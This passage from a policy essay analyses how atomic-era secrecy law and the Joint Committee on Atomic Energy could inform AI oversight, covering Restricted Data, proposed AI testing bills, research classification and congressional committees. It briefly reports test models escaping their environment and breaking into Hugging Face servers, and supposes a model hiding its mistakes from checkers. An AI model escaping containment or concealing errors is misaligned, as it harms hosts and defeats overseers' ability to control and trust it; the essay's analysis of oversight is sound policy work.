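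The clearest failure came in the Reagan administration, when officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua without telling the intelligence committees. As with Strauss in the 1950s, the officials responsible for informing Congress had decided not to. Kaiser (2006), in *A Joint Committee on Intelligence and Alternatives*, records that among the legislators who investigated the affair, the minority, which largely defended the White House, supported a joint committee on intelligence based on the atomic model, while the majority opposed one. Part of the appeal of a joint committee has always been that fewer people in Congress would know the secrets.

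### The 2004 proposal to revive the model

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed that Congress create either a joint committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each house with power both to authorise and to fund intelligence programmes. Two months later Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to bar Congress from adjourning until it had adopted one of the two.

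Supporters of a joint intelligence committee expected agencies to be franker with one small committee than with two larger ones. They also thought members would take the job more seriously if they knew nobody else was overseeing the agencies. A spokesman for the 9/11 Commission recalled that the atomic committee had enjoyed "a lot of prestige". By its last year, though, six of its 18 seats were vacant. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, a senior Republican Senate aide said that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" and that one for intelligence would weaken oversight.

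The best argument for the aide's view, set out by Kaiser, is that if a single committee grows too close to the agencies it oversees, Congress has no second committee to notice. The atomic committee's record on the uranium miners makes this a serious worry. Opponents also disliked giving the House and Senate equal numbers of seats when the House has more than four times as many members, and feared that the committee would lose experience if its chairmanship alternated between the houses every two years.

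The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could recreate the old committee's power even if it copied the law. After *Chadha*, a new committee could not threaten a legislative veto. It also could not expect the deference most members had shown the old committee on atomic energy, because by 2004 nearly every member had a strong interest in terrorism.

Congress gave no single official reason for leaving out a joint intelligence committee, but its choices suggest that members were unwilling to give up control over money. After a group of 22 senators considered the 9/11 Commission's advice, the Senate adopted smaller changes on 9 October 2004. It ended term limits on its intelligence committee and cut the membership from 17 to 15. It also called for a new intelligence subcommittee within the existing appropriations committee, rather than giving the intelligence committee the power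 to fund the agencies. The intelligence bills that both houses passed that month contained no joint committee, and 20 years later the House and Senate still oversaw intelligence separately.

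## Restricted Data, AI models and proposals for a statutory AI secrecy category

Congress has never passed a secrecy law for AI like the one it wrote for nuclear weapons. In 2026 the White House, the Commerce Department and a few companies decided what the public could learn about the most capable models, and officials classified only part of what they withheld.

### Who kept AI secrets in 2026

The president's June order on AI left officials to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and on what terms developers would voluntarily give the government early access to them. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework covering these questions but declined to publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google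 and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official told reporters that the White House had no duty to "broadcast" unclassified material.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies in September for the framework's text and the names of the participants. It argues in *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms and legal basis it has not seen. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the administration refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wants the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The presidential order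 bans classifying information to avoid embarrassment, but that ban does not apply to the framework because nobody has classified it.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, public access to both stopped worldwide within 90 minutes, and the government had never before used this authority on an AI model. Officials then let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without publishing the partners' names or how they were chosen, and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

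Companies made the third decision themselves. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Executive classification does not normally cover a private company's own discovery, so the government depended on the companies' cooperation, as it did when cryptographers agreed to voluntary review in 1981.

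### How far the Atomic Energy Act already covers AI

The government has more power over nuclear information. If a chatbot describes how the parts of a warhead fit together, its answer is "data" on the design of atomic weapons, regardless of who or what produced it. Zhang and Henderson therefore argue that a model's output can be Restricted Data even if the model only combined public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* ruling, in which a judge accepted that assembling public facts could reveal a secret.

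The statute's text supports their argument about the definition. Officials long ago declassified most of the nuclear physics that a model can reproduce, but a new and accurate design detail would meet the definition. They also see a high chance that courts would find a violation, which is harder to accept. The ruling binds no other court, and a conviction under section 224 of the Act requires at least reason to expect that the disclosure would harm the United States or help another country. A developer may not know that its model has given a stranger a dangerous answer.

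Zhang and Henderson suggest that developers' own warnings could establish the missing knowledge. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were getting substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But a general forecast is weak evidence that a company knew what a particular answer would contain. If courts accepted it, companies would also have a reason to stop testing their models and publishing warnings. The government's case would be much stronger if officials had told the company that its model was producing a specific secret and the company had carried on regardless.

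Zhang and Henderson make a more ambitious argument about model weights. If the weights of an open model, which anyone can download, contain nuclear information, they think the model might be born secret, or perhaps only the weights that hold the information. For a closed model, which users reach through the company's servers, they think filters could block the dangerous answers, so only the outputs would be secret.

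This distinction confuses the Act's definition of Restricted Data with its penalties for communicating it. A warhead drawing in a locked safe is still Restricted Data, because the definition depends on the subject of the data, not on who can access it. Likewise, filtering a model's answers does not change whether its weights contain the drawing. The filter does affect whether the company has communicated the drawing, which is what section 224 punishes. On this reading, a company could hold Restricted Data on ordinary commercial servers without committing a crime, since the Act does not forbid private people from possessing it.

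It is also unclear what "embedded" means. The easy case is a model that has memorised a leaked document and can repeat it word for word. A model trained only on open physics that can derive a working design is harder to classify, because it is in the same position as Howard Morland or any good physicist, and a physicist's brain is not considered Restricted Data. Identifying which weights hold the restricted information is not yet practical either, because researchers still understand little about how a model's weights produce its output.

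The Energy Department's procedure for classifying private information, which requires a signed decision and public notice, suits one company with one enrichment process, but not a model that answers questions from the public all day. The Act would be most workable against a single event, the release of an open model. If officials had already extracted a secret from the model, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the company from publishing the weights. The court would need to act before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

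The Act may also limit how states can regulate AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped to create. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law, so courts might hold that only the federal government can regulate the nuclear part of that risk. That would leave the matter to the Energy Department and the attorney general, both of whom answer to the president.

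They end by suggesting that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps than on restricting information. For nuclear weapons, one obvious later step is obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

### Testing models for nuclear secrets

A company can't easily find out on its own whether its model produces Restricted Data. Its staff may not know which facts are secret, and officials who confirmed that an answer was correct would reveal the secret. Testing therefore suits the national laboratories, whose cleared scientists can judge the answers. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating risks to highly classified information such as nuclear secrets.

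In July 2026 Maloy and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to give this work a basis in statute. H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the National Nuclear Security Administration run a programme to test advanced models at the laboratories. Developers would have to provide secure access and technical information. According to Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill applies only to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. The Energy Department would send Congress a first report within a year and annual updates during the programme's seven years.

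The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" as any of five events: the generation of Restricted Data; help that would probably serve someone trying to get a nuclear weapon or material unlawfully; loss of control of weapons or facilities; a foreign adversary or terrorist group gaining access to such a system; and "scheming behavior" that relates to weapons or stockpiles.

Counting the *generation* of Restricted Data as an incident avoids several of the problems with section 224. If a model wrote out a warhead detail for a cleared tester, nobody would have committed a crime, because nobody had disclosed anything intending to harm the country, but officials would still have to study the incident. The wording also assumes that an AI model's output can be Restricted Data, so if the bill passed, government lawyers could cite it as a sign that Congress agrees.

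The bill's weak point is its size test. A small team could take a capable open model, remove its safeguards and train it further on nuclear engineering, and the programme would not test the result. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told Deseret News that many smaller companies train their models on the answers of larger ones, so testing the large models would in effect test the small ones too, but this holds only if the smaller company adds nothing of its own.

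S. 2938, a broader bill before the U.S. Congress, would have the Energy Department offer "standardized and classified testing" for all kinds of dangers. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Congress Docket's summary, the department could change this definition only with Congress's approval. Senator McMahon similarly insisted in 1946 that officials should not be able to widen the scope of a crime.

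Neither bill would make AI research secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration would also need new authority to guard AI secrets in general, because the U.S. Code section *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* limits its AI research spending to its nuclear security missions.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-wrote several of the papers that treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI. The institute's researchers fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and want governments to be able to halt its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Scher and Peter Barnett wrote that governments and developers might have to restrict publication of "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. They listed the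 born secret doctrine and the Invention Secrecy Act among the precedents worth studying.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and others, explains why limits on computer chips would not be enough. Each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. If research continued, a dangerous model would eventually fit on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The treaty would therefore ban some research and require monitoring of other research, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

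Supporters of these proposals want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, rather than to prevent executive capture. Presidential control of that knowledge would be a side effect. The draft treaty answers the charge that it would help authoritarians. It argues that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would reduce the risk of abuse. The comparison may be right, but it supports halting the technology, and is much less reassuring about a government that restricts everyone else's research while continuing its own.

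*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban. Organisations doing high-risk work would submit results for review before publication, under a process modelled on the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act. Scher acknowledges that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect, and that officials could misuse some of the monitoring for political repression.

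### Mark and Scher on the law

The most thorough legal analysis is *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers two policies. Under "approval regulation", a company would need a licence to train or release a powerful model. Under research classification, the government would keep certain findings secret, including those made outside government. Mark and Scher think both policies are sound, but expect classification to be much harder to defend in court.

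They argue that the president could not set up either scheme alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a climate rule because it would have restructured the electricity market without clear permission from Congress. Agencies now need such permission before they settle questions of major economic or political importance, and AI, which drew more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024, surely raises such questions. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must decide what a statute allows without deferring to the agency's reading.

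They also do not think an existing law would be enough. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for an order on AI that has since been revoked. That law lets a president secure supplies for national defence by giving military orders priority or banning the hoarding of scarce materials. Model weights are not scarce in that sense, since anyone who has them can copy them, and a power to obtain supplies is a poor basis for banning publication. Mark and Scher found no standing authority to classify AI research. The export-control directive of June 2026 shows that an administration may act on an old statute anyway, but the directive cut off access to two products and did not make any research secret.

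They also want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of ordinary rulemaking. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60 or longer, and a second review 90 more. New models would appear before the rule did. This delay is a real problem, but in a law about secrecy, skipping public comment would remove one of the few chances outsiders have to object that a category is too broad before it binds them.

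The harder obstacle is free speech. Mark and Scher start from *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. Judges in that case treated code that people write and read as a form of expression. By that reasoning, the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers discuss and students learn in courses, but probably not weights, which are trillions of numbers that direct a machine's operation and that people can't understand by reading. The Supreme Court has never ruled on either point.

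Research papers, especially academic ones, are the most clearly protected. An agency could declare a paper secret, but if the author still planned to publish, the government would have to ask a court for an order blocking publication, known as a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect judges to demand proof that publishing would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test they take from the Pentagon Papers case. Only two justices signed the opinion containing those words, so the standard is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest, though courts would probably require something close to it.

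In 1979 the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw "no demonstration of AI destruction" that could serve the same purpose. There is more evidence now. In July 2026, as Protect Democracy recounts, models under test at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 700 AI agents took part. Government lawyers could use the incident to show that AI can do harm without human direction. They would still have to connect that harm to the document in front of the judge, and it is hard to see how they could prove that one paper on training methods would *surely* lead to a disaster.

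Licensing is easier to defend because the government would be controlling a product's release. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions come quickly, the applicant can appeal to a judge and the government must justify a refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training for terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent. That precedent would help a government more in preventing the publication of dangerous weights than in suppressing an idea.

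Mark and Scher do not make clear whether Congress or an agency would decide which AI research is secret, a distinction that matters a great deal for executive capture. They place future AI secrets under "National Defense Information", their heading for everything classified, whether by executive order, agency rule or statute, and treat Restricted Data as its most extreme form. They quote Congress's definition of Restricted Data as their model, yet they also write that agencies would receive authority to classify different forms of research. A president could not add subjects to a category that Congress had defined. But if Congress merely authorised an agency to classify AI research, the president would have much the same discretion as under executive classification, with criminal penalties for private citizens added.

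### A copied definition applied to five documents

If Congress chose the first kind of law, it could adapt section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act by replacing the nuclear terms with AI terms. The new category would cover all data concerning the design, training or use of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the production of its weights, or the running of those weights, except data that an agency had declassified. Deseret News lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have probably used that much computing power.

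A 2017 paper describing the transformer would become secret on the day the law took effect, because every system above the threshold may use the design and the definition makes no exception for public knowledge. The agency would have to declassify most of the field's literature at once, as officials of the wartime project had to do with nuclear physics. Otherwise, every university library would be in breach of the law.

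A student who invents a training method on eight chips would be worse off, because the student could not tell whether the method was secret. It would count as data on the design of a large system if it worked at that scale, but only a company with a great deal of computing power could test that. Scher notes that many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. The law would also cover a large share of useful research. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the methods behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or around 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

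The law's purpose would be to keep the weights of covered systems secret, and the definition plainly includes them. Unfortunately, the word "use" also extends the definition to information about how customers use those systems. A lawyer's saved conversation with a chatbot is data concerning the use of a covered system, and so is a newspaper's review of the chatbot. Section 11(y) is equally broad for atomic weapons, but only the armed forces use those.

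The fourth document is a safety test that finds that a covered model hides its mistakes from the people checking it. This too concerns the system's design and use, so it would be secret from birth, and the tester would need the agency's permission to warn anyone. The reports on the Hugging Face break-in would also have been secret if the models were above the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page account of why its safeguards had failed, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that other developers need this kind of prompt disclosure to fix the same fault.

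The last example is a memo in which an employee of a government AI project records that an official ordered the staff to compile files on the president's opponents. The memo is also secret because it describes a use of the system. The Energy Department bans classifying information to hide a crime, but that ban is only a regulation, so a statute copied from the Act would not include it. Under a born secret law, the memo would also be secret without any official classifying it. The employee would have to decide, at the risk of prosecution, whether showing it to a member of Congress counted as disclosing it with reason to believe that a foreign nation would benefit. In 1979, four scientists wrote a letter to Senator Glenn, and it was classified.

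### What Congress would have to exclude

Most of this breadth comes from the words "all data", so a drafter could start by limiting the category to model weights and the specific engineering details that would let a rival reproduce them, rather than everything concerning design and use. Customers' conversations and general descriptions of what a system can do would then fall outside the category.

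To protect the published paper, a statute needs to exclude anything lawfully in print before an official gives notice. Representative McCloskey proposed something close to this for nuclear information in 1980. Private work done without government money, like the student's, could stay open until a named senior official signed an order, with a short deadline and an appeal to a judge. The government would sometimes lose a secret because a student published before anyone noticed, but the alternative is to criminalize people who cannot know they are breaking the law.

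Safety results are more difficult because a finding of danger can also show people how to exploit it. For example, a report that a model can break into a bank is a useful warning, but a transcript of the break-in could help others repeat it. The statute could exclude the existence, severity and cause of a danger from secrecy while protecting the steps needed to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI drew roughly that line in December 2026, when they announced that the cryptographic weaknesses existed and which newer standards were unaffected, but withheld the methods. The distinction will not always be so clear, because the cause of a failure may be what an attacker needs to know. Officials would also be tempted to claim that every embarrassing finding reveals how to exploit a danger.

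To cover the memo, the exclusion would have to depend on who receives it as well as what it contains. Evidence of a crime or an abuse of power may contain real secrets, such as the location of a data centre, and the employee may not know which details matter. The law could therefore let anyone give the complete document to certain cleared recipients outside the president's control, even if the employee turned out to be mistaken about the crime. Scher recommends secure and anonymous channels for people who report secret AI projects, and cites a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The proposal targets people who break a ban on research, but the same protections would suit staff inside a government AI project. The exclusion should not extend to model weights, since nobody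 needs to hand over a working model to prove that an official misused it.

The threshold would cause trouble even with good exclusions. The category "atomic weapon" still fits after 80 years, but 10^26 operations will not stay a good measure of danger. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, then after five years a developer could match today's 10^26 system with about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold. Congress could let the agency lower the number, but that would give officials the power to create new secrets, which McMahon's committee refused them. Or Congress could keep that decision for itself, as S. 2938 would, and risk acting slowly. That risk is preferable for anyone who wants the statute to restrain a president.

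### Chips, copies and owners

The government's control of plutonium and enriched uranium reinforced atomic secrecy. Mark and Scher compare chips to this fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison holds for training, since a run above the threshold needs a large data centre that would be difficult to hide. It fails after training because the weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies it has the finished model without needing the data centre that trained it.

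Unlike a warhead in a silo, an AI system also reveals information when people use it. A company can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and recover part of the larger model's ability. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that researchers have extracted pieces of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Sella Nevo, who led a study of model security at the research organisation RAND, said there was no reliable way to put a model on the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract its secrets. A secrecy statute would therefore protect a model that only the government used much better than one open to the public.

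The people who work on AI are also harder to control. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, so many might be denied a security clearance or wait years for one. Those who disliked the restrictions could take jobs elsewhere. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that engineers whom the government sent to rural North Dakota would leave for a start-up. Nevo replied that the strictest rules need apply only to the small groups with direct access to the weights, which is another reason to prefer a narrow category.

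Ownership may be the largest difference. In 1946 the government ran nearly the whole nuclear field, whereas private companies own today's leading AI models and most of the knowledge behind them. They keep much of that knowledge secret for commercial reasons, but they can choose to disclose it. OpenAI, for example, did not need government permission to explain the Hugging Face break-in. Under a born-secret law, it would need consent from the agency, whose head the president could probably dismiss.

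That loss would matter most if a president were misusing a model that a company had built, because the company's managers and staff would be among the few outsiders who knew about it. Relying on them too heavily would be unwise, since companies that want contracts and licences have reasons to stay quiet. When the energy secretary classified part of the SILEX enrichment process in 2001, its owners did not object.

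## Proposals for a joint congressional committee and a civilian commission for AI

If companies stay quiet about a president's misuse of their models, Congress will need its own way to find out. In late 2026 several Democratic senators proposed a new committee for AI, and one of them, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, based her proposal on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

### The proposals for a committee

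In early December, Slotkin called for an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wants a bipartisan committee of both houses. In a written statement, Slotkin (2026) described a committee "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Only Congress as a whole can pass laws, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to both chambers, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The statement does not specify the number of members, a term or rules on access to secrets.

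She refers to "the industry," whereas the Joint Committee created in 1946 oversaw a government agency that owned nearly everything in its field. A committee with a mandate to question AI companies would not automatically have a right to information from a project inside the Energy or Defense Department.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also proposes a joint committee of both houses in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It is mainly worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, and thinks the danger is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. That danger could arise in a company or government laboratory. The word "select" leaves the committee's duration and powers open. Most select committees are temporary and can only recommend legislation, but the House and Senate intelligence committees, which are also select committees,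 are permanent and write bills.

Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, made a joint committee part of his campaign. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the committee would develop bipartisan legislation with help from a range of experts, while existing committees oversaw the AI sector. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled both legislation and oversight. Much of its hold over the Atomic Energy Commission came from doing both, since officials who withheld a document might later need a bill from the same members. As of 23 November, 16 senators publicly backed Schumer and six, including Slotkin, backed Van Hollen, with about 31 undecided or silent.

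Other senators want a Senate-only committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Schumer and Van Hollen to consider a select committee that would complement the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Gallego gives more detail on the committee's powers. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants both parties to share its leadership and seats, and wants it to issue subpoenas, hold hearings on national security concerns and recommend legislation. Such a committee would still be weaker than the atomic committee, which wrote its own bills.

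*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. The two houses can create a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which does not need President Trump's signature. Democrats would still need some Republican support, because ending a Senate debate normally takes 60 senators and Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democrats.

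But a resolution binds only Congress. To make the energy secretary or the defence secretary keep the committee "fully and currently informed", Congress would have to pass a law, which Trump could veto. Herbert Jasper doubted in 1975 that the Atomic Energy Commission would have kept Congress's joint committee informed if only a resolution had required it. A committee created by resolution, which is the kind Democrats could create soonest, could therefore hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but would lack the legal right to be kept informed, the right that most distinguished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

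### Expert commissions and technical staff

Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Center for American Progress, proposes a different body in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Congress would appoint a commission of committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts, and give it six months to make a first report. The commission would determine what the government should do and what capabilities it needs, what developers and their customers are responsible for, how information about risks should flow, and which alliances matter most.

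Baird's precedents are the inquiries into intelligence after the Cold War and after the September 2001 attacks, both of which gave advice and then closed. Such a commission could design an overseer, and its third question bears directly on who tells Congress what. It could not act as the overseer, because a president who wanted to hide something could wait for it to finish. Its subject is also the regulation of companies. A separate bipartisan bill would create a commission on AI and the economy, with an interim report within seven months, according to MeriTalk's *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI* (2026).

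Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should first rebuild its technical staff. From 1974 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent analysis of subjects from acid rain to lie detectors. House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it. Van Hollen wants to bring it back, independent of the executive branch.

The atomic committee's history supports Moran on the need for expertise. The committee borrowed agency experts, who helped its members ask good questions but left them partly dependent on the people they were questioning. An AI committee would need staff who could tell whether a test had been hard enough to reveal what a model can do. A revived office could supply them, but a general duty to advise Congress would not give its analysts the clearances, model access and computing power they would need to run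 their own tests on a secret project.

### Which of the old powers Congress could grant now

Most of the Joint Committee's powers are still lawful.

| Power of the Joint Committee | Available today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sole right to handle bills on its subject | Yes, through the rules of each house | Existing committees would have to give up their work on AI |
| Right to be "fully and currently informed" | Yes, by statute | The 1946 Act set no penalty, and presidents can claim executive privilege |
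| Subpoenas and its own experts | Yes | Courts enforce subpoenas slowly, and few AI experts hold clearances |
| Regular bills to authorise spending | Yes | Congress often funds programmes without a current authorisation |
| Questioning nominees | Yes, for its senators | A president can rely on acting officials for a time |
| Classifying its own documents | Yes, by statute | It can keep other members of Congress in the dark |
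| Waiting periods before a decision takes effect | Yes | They only delay the decision |
| Blocking a decision by concurrent resolution | No | The Supreme Court ended this in *Chadha* in 1983 |

The first power, a monopoly over legislation, would be the hardest to recover, for political reasons. Few members of Congress cared about atomic energy in 1946, so few minded giving up jurisdiction over it. AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate, and their chairs will not readily surrender AI bills on banking, defence or health to 18 colleagues. The monopoly would also be easy to lose, because the Constitution lets each house set its own rules. Either house could take bills away from the committee without the consent of the other or the president. House Democrats did much the same to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in January 1977.

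Lewis Strauss partly avoided the Atomic Energy Act's duty to inform the joint committee by holding a second post as a presidential adviser. A new statute could make the duty harder to avoid by attaching it to the information instead of the office. If the AI project's staff measured a new capability, they would have to send the result to the committee even if someone had also discussed it with the president. The president's lawyers could still claim privilege over the advice, but their claim over the test result would be much weaker.

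### Substitutes for the legislative veto

Congress can still slow a decision, put an end date on the authority for it, or withhold the money.

A waiting period is the simplest of these. For example, the project could be required to tell the committee 30 days before it trains a much larger model or connects one to military networks. The committee could use the time to question officials, propose changes or alert the rest of Congress. But to stop the plan against the president's wishes, Congress would need to override a veto, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The waiting period also needs an exception for emergencies, and a president would be tempted to declare an emergency to avoid the wait.

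If the project's authority expires, the president has to get a new law passed to continue it. Congress could permit the project to train and use its most capable models for one year, after which both would be unlawful without a new law. A majority in either house could then end the authority by not renewing it, and 41 senators could usually do so by refusing to end debate. The president could not veto this, because there would be no bill to veto. Congress let a Patriot Act surveillance power lapse in this way in March 2020.

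Congress would find it harder to let an AI project lapse. Members would fear giving China the lead, and an abrupt stop might leave a dangerous model without the staff who guard it. The statute could reduce that second risk by letting security, testing and shutdown work continue after the deadline. The deadline would have to apply to using models as well as training them, because the government would still have the model weights after its authority to train new models expired.

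Congress could use a funding condition to forbid spending on the next model until the committee had received full test results for the current one. This is lawful because the money depends on an event that the project controls. If the money depended on the committee's approval, the condition would be a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in 1983. Congress has kept writing approval clauses since then, and agencies often follow them informally because the same members write their next budget. An agency might not follow one if the president directly ordered it not to.

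A funding condition also works only if the project needs the money. Reagan administration officials got around a congressional ban on funding the Nicaraguan rebels by using proceeds from their arms sales to Iran. An AI project could find outside support more easily if it were the joint venture that Leopold Aschenbrenner pictured, with companies that already own the data centres. The condition would have to cover donated computing power and company-paid staff.

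Expiry gives Congress the most leverage because a project's authority lapses if Congress does nothing, which is the easiest course for it to take. But expiry is slow. If a project hides something in February and its authority runs until December, the deadline has no effect for ten months unless someone tells the committee sooner.

### Who would run the project

The 1946 Act set up a commission as well as a committee. For a government AI project, the nearest modern equivalent to the commission is the board proposed in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Congress would give this board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the project's main decisions, particularly to train a new model or to give an existing one wider permissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar role, since it must license a reactor before anyone can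 run it.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and most of the design addresses AI that escapes human control. The design requires technical teams to report every quarter, each time the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows any of the listed capabilities. A geopolitics division would prepare plans for emergencies including internal power grabs, theft of model weights and threats of military action. Because the project's own staff would write these plans, they would offer little protection against a power grab by the people in charge of the project.

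S. 2938 would instead assign testing of advanced AI systems to the Energy Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. That might work for companies' models, because the department has no obvious reason to excuse a dangerous one. But if the department also ran a government AI project, it would be testing its own systems, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a third option, a new federal agency for advanced AI, in a bill that would also ban superintelligence, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

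In 1946 Congress protected the atomic commissioners from dismissal at will, in nearly the same words it had used for the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissal was lawful, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

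The Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the majority opinion, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." Schonfeld (2026), in *Supreme Court strengthens Trump’s firing power at independent agencies*, expects the ruling to affect about two dozen multi-member agencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it leaves the president with "far greater power than ever before".

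An AI commission copied from the 1946 Commission would therefore lose its main defence. Congress could still give its five members long, staggered terms, but a new president could dismiss them all on the first day. The Court did not extend its ruling to the governors of the Federal Reserve, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). A similar exception would be harder to justify for an AI commission, because building systems with military uses is much closer to the president's role as commander in chief than setting interest rates is. Congress could not keep the power of dismissal for itself either, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

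Congress can still decide whether the project may continue when the board's seats are empty. A president gains by dismissing the board if the project may proceed unless the board objects. Congress could instead require a quorum of confirmed members to approve before the project trains or connects a model, so that dismissing them would stop the project until the Senate confirmed replacements. For this to work, the law would have to bar temporary appointees, and senators would have to be willing to leave the project idle. The requirement would give the Senate some of the influence that the members' job security once provided.

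The president cannot dismiss members of Congress or their staff, so after *Slaughter*, a system meant to restrain the president has to rely more on the committee and less on the commission than the 1946 system did.

### A president hides a capability

Suppose Congress has created the joint committee and the civilian commission, and the project's engineers find that a new model can break into almost any phone. The same day, the president tells the director to keep the result from the committee, and the director moves it into a special access programme where 40 people can read it.

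Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the engineers would report the capability to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, and the project's internal audit and risk teams. All of these people work for the executive branch, and the plan doesn't include telling anyone in Congress. If a private company were running the computers, a few of its employees might also know.

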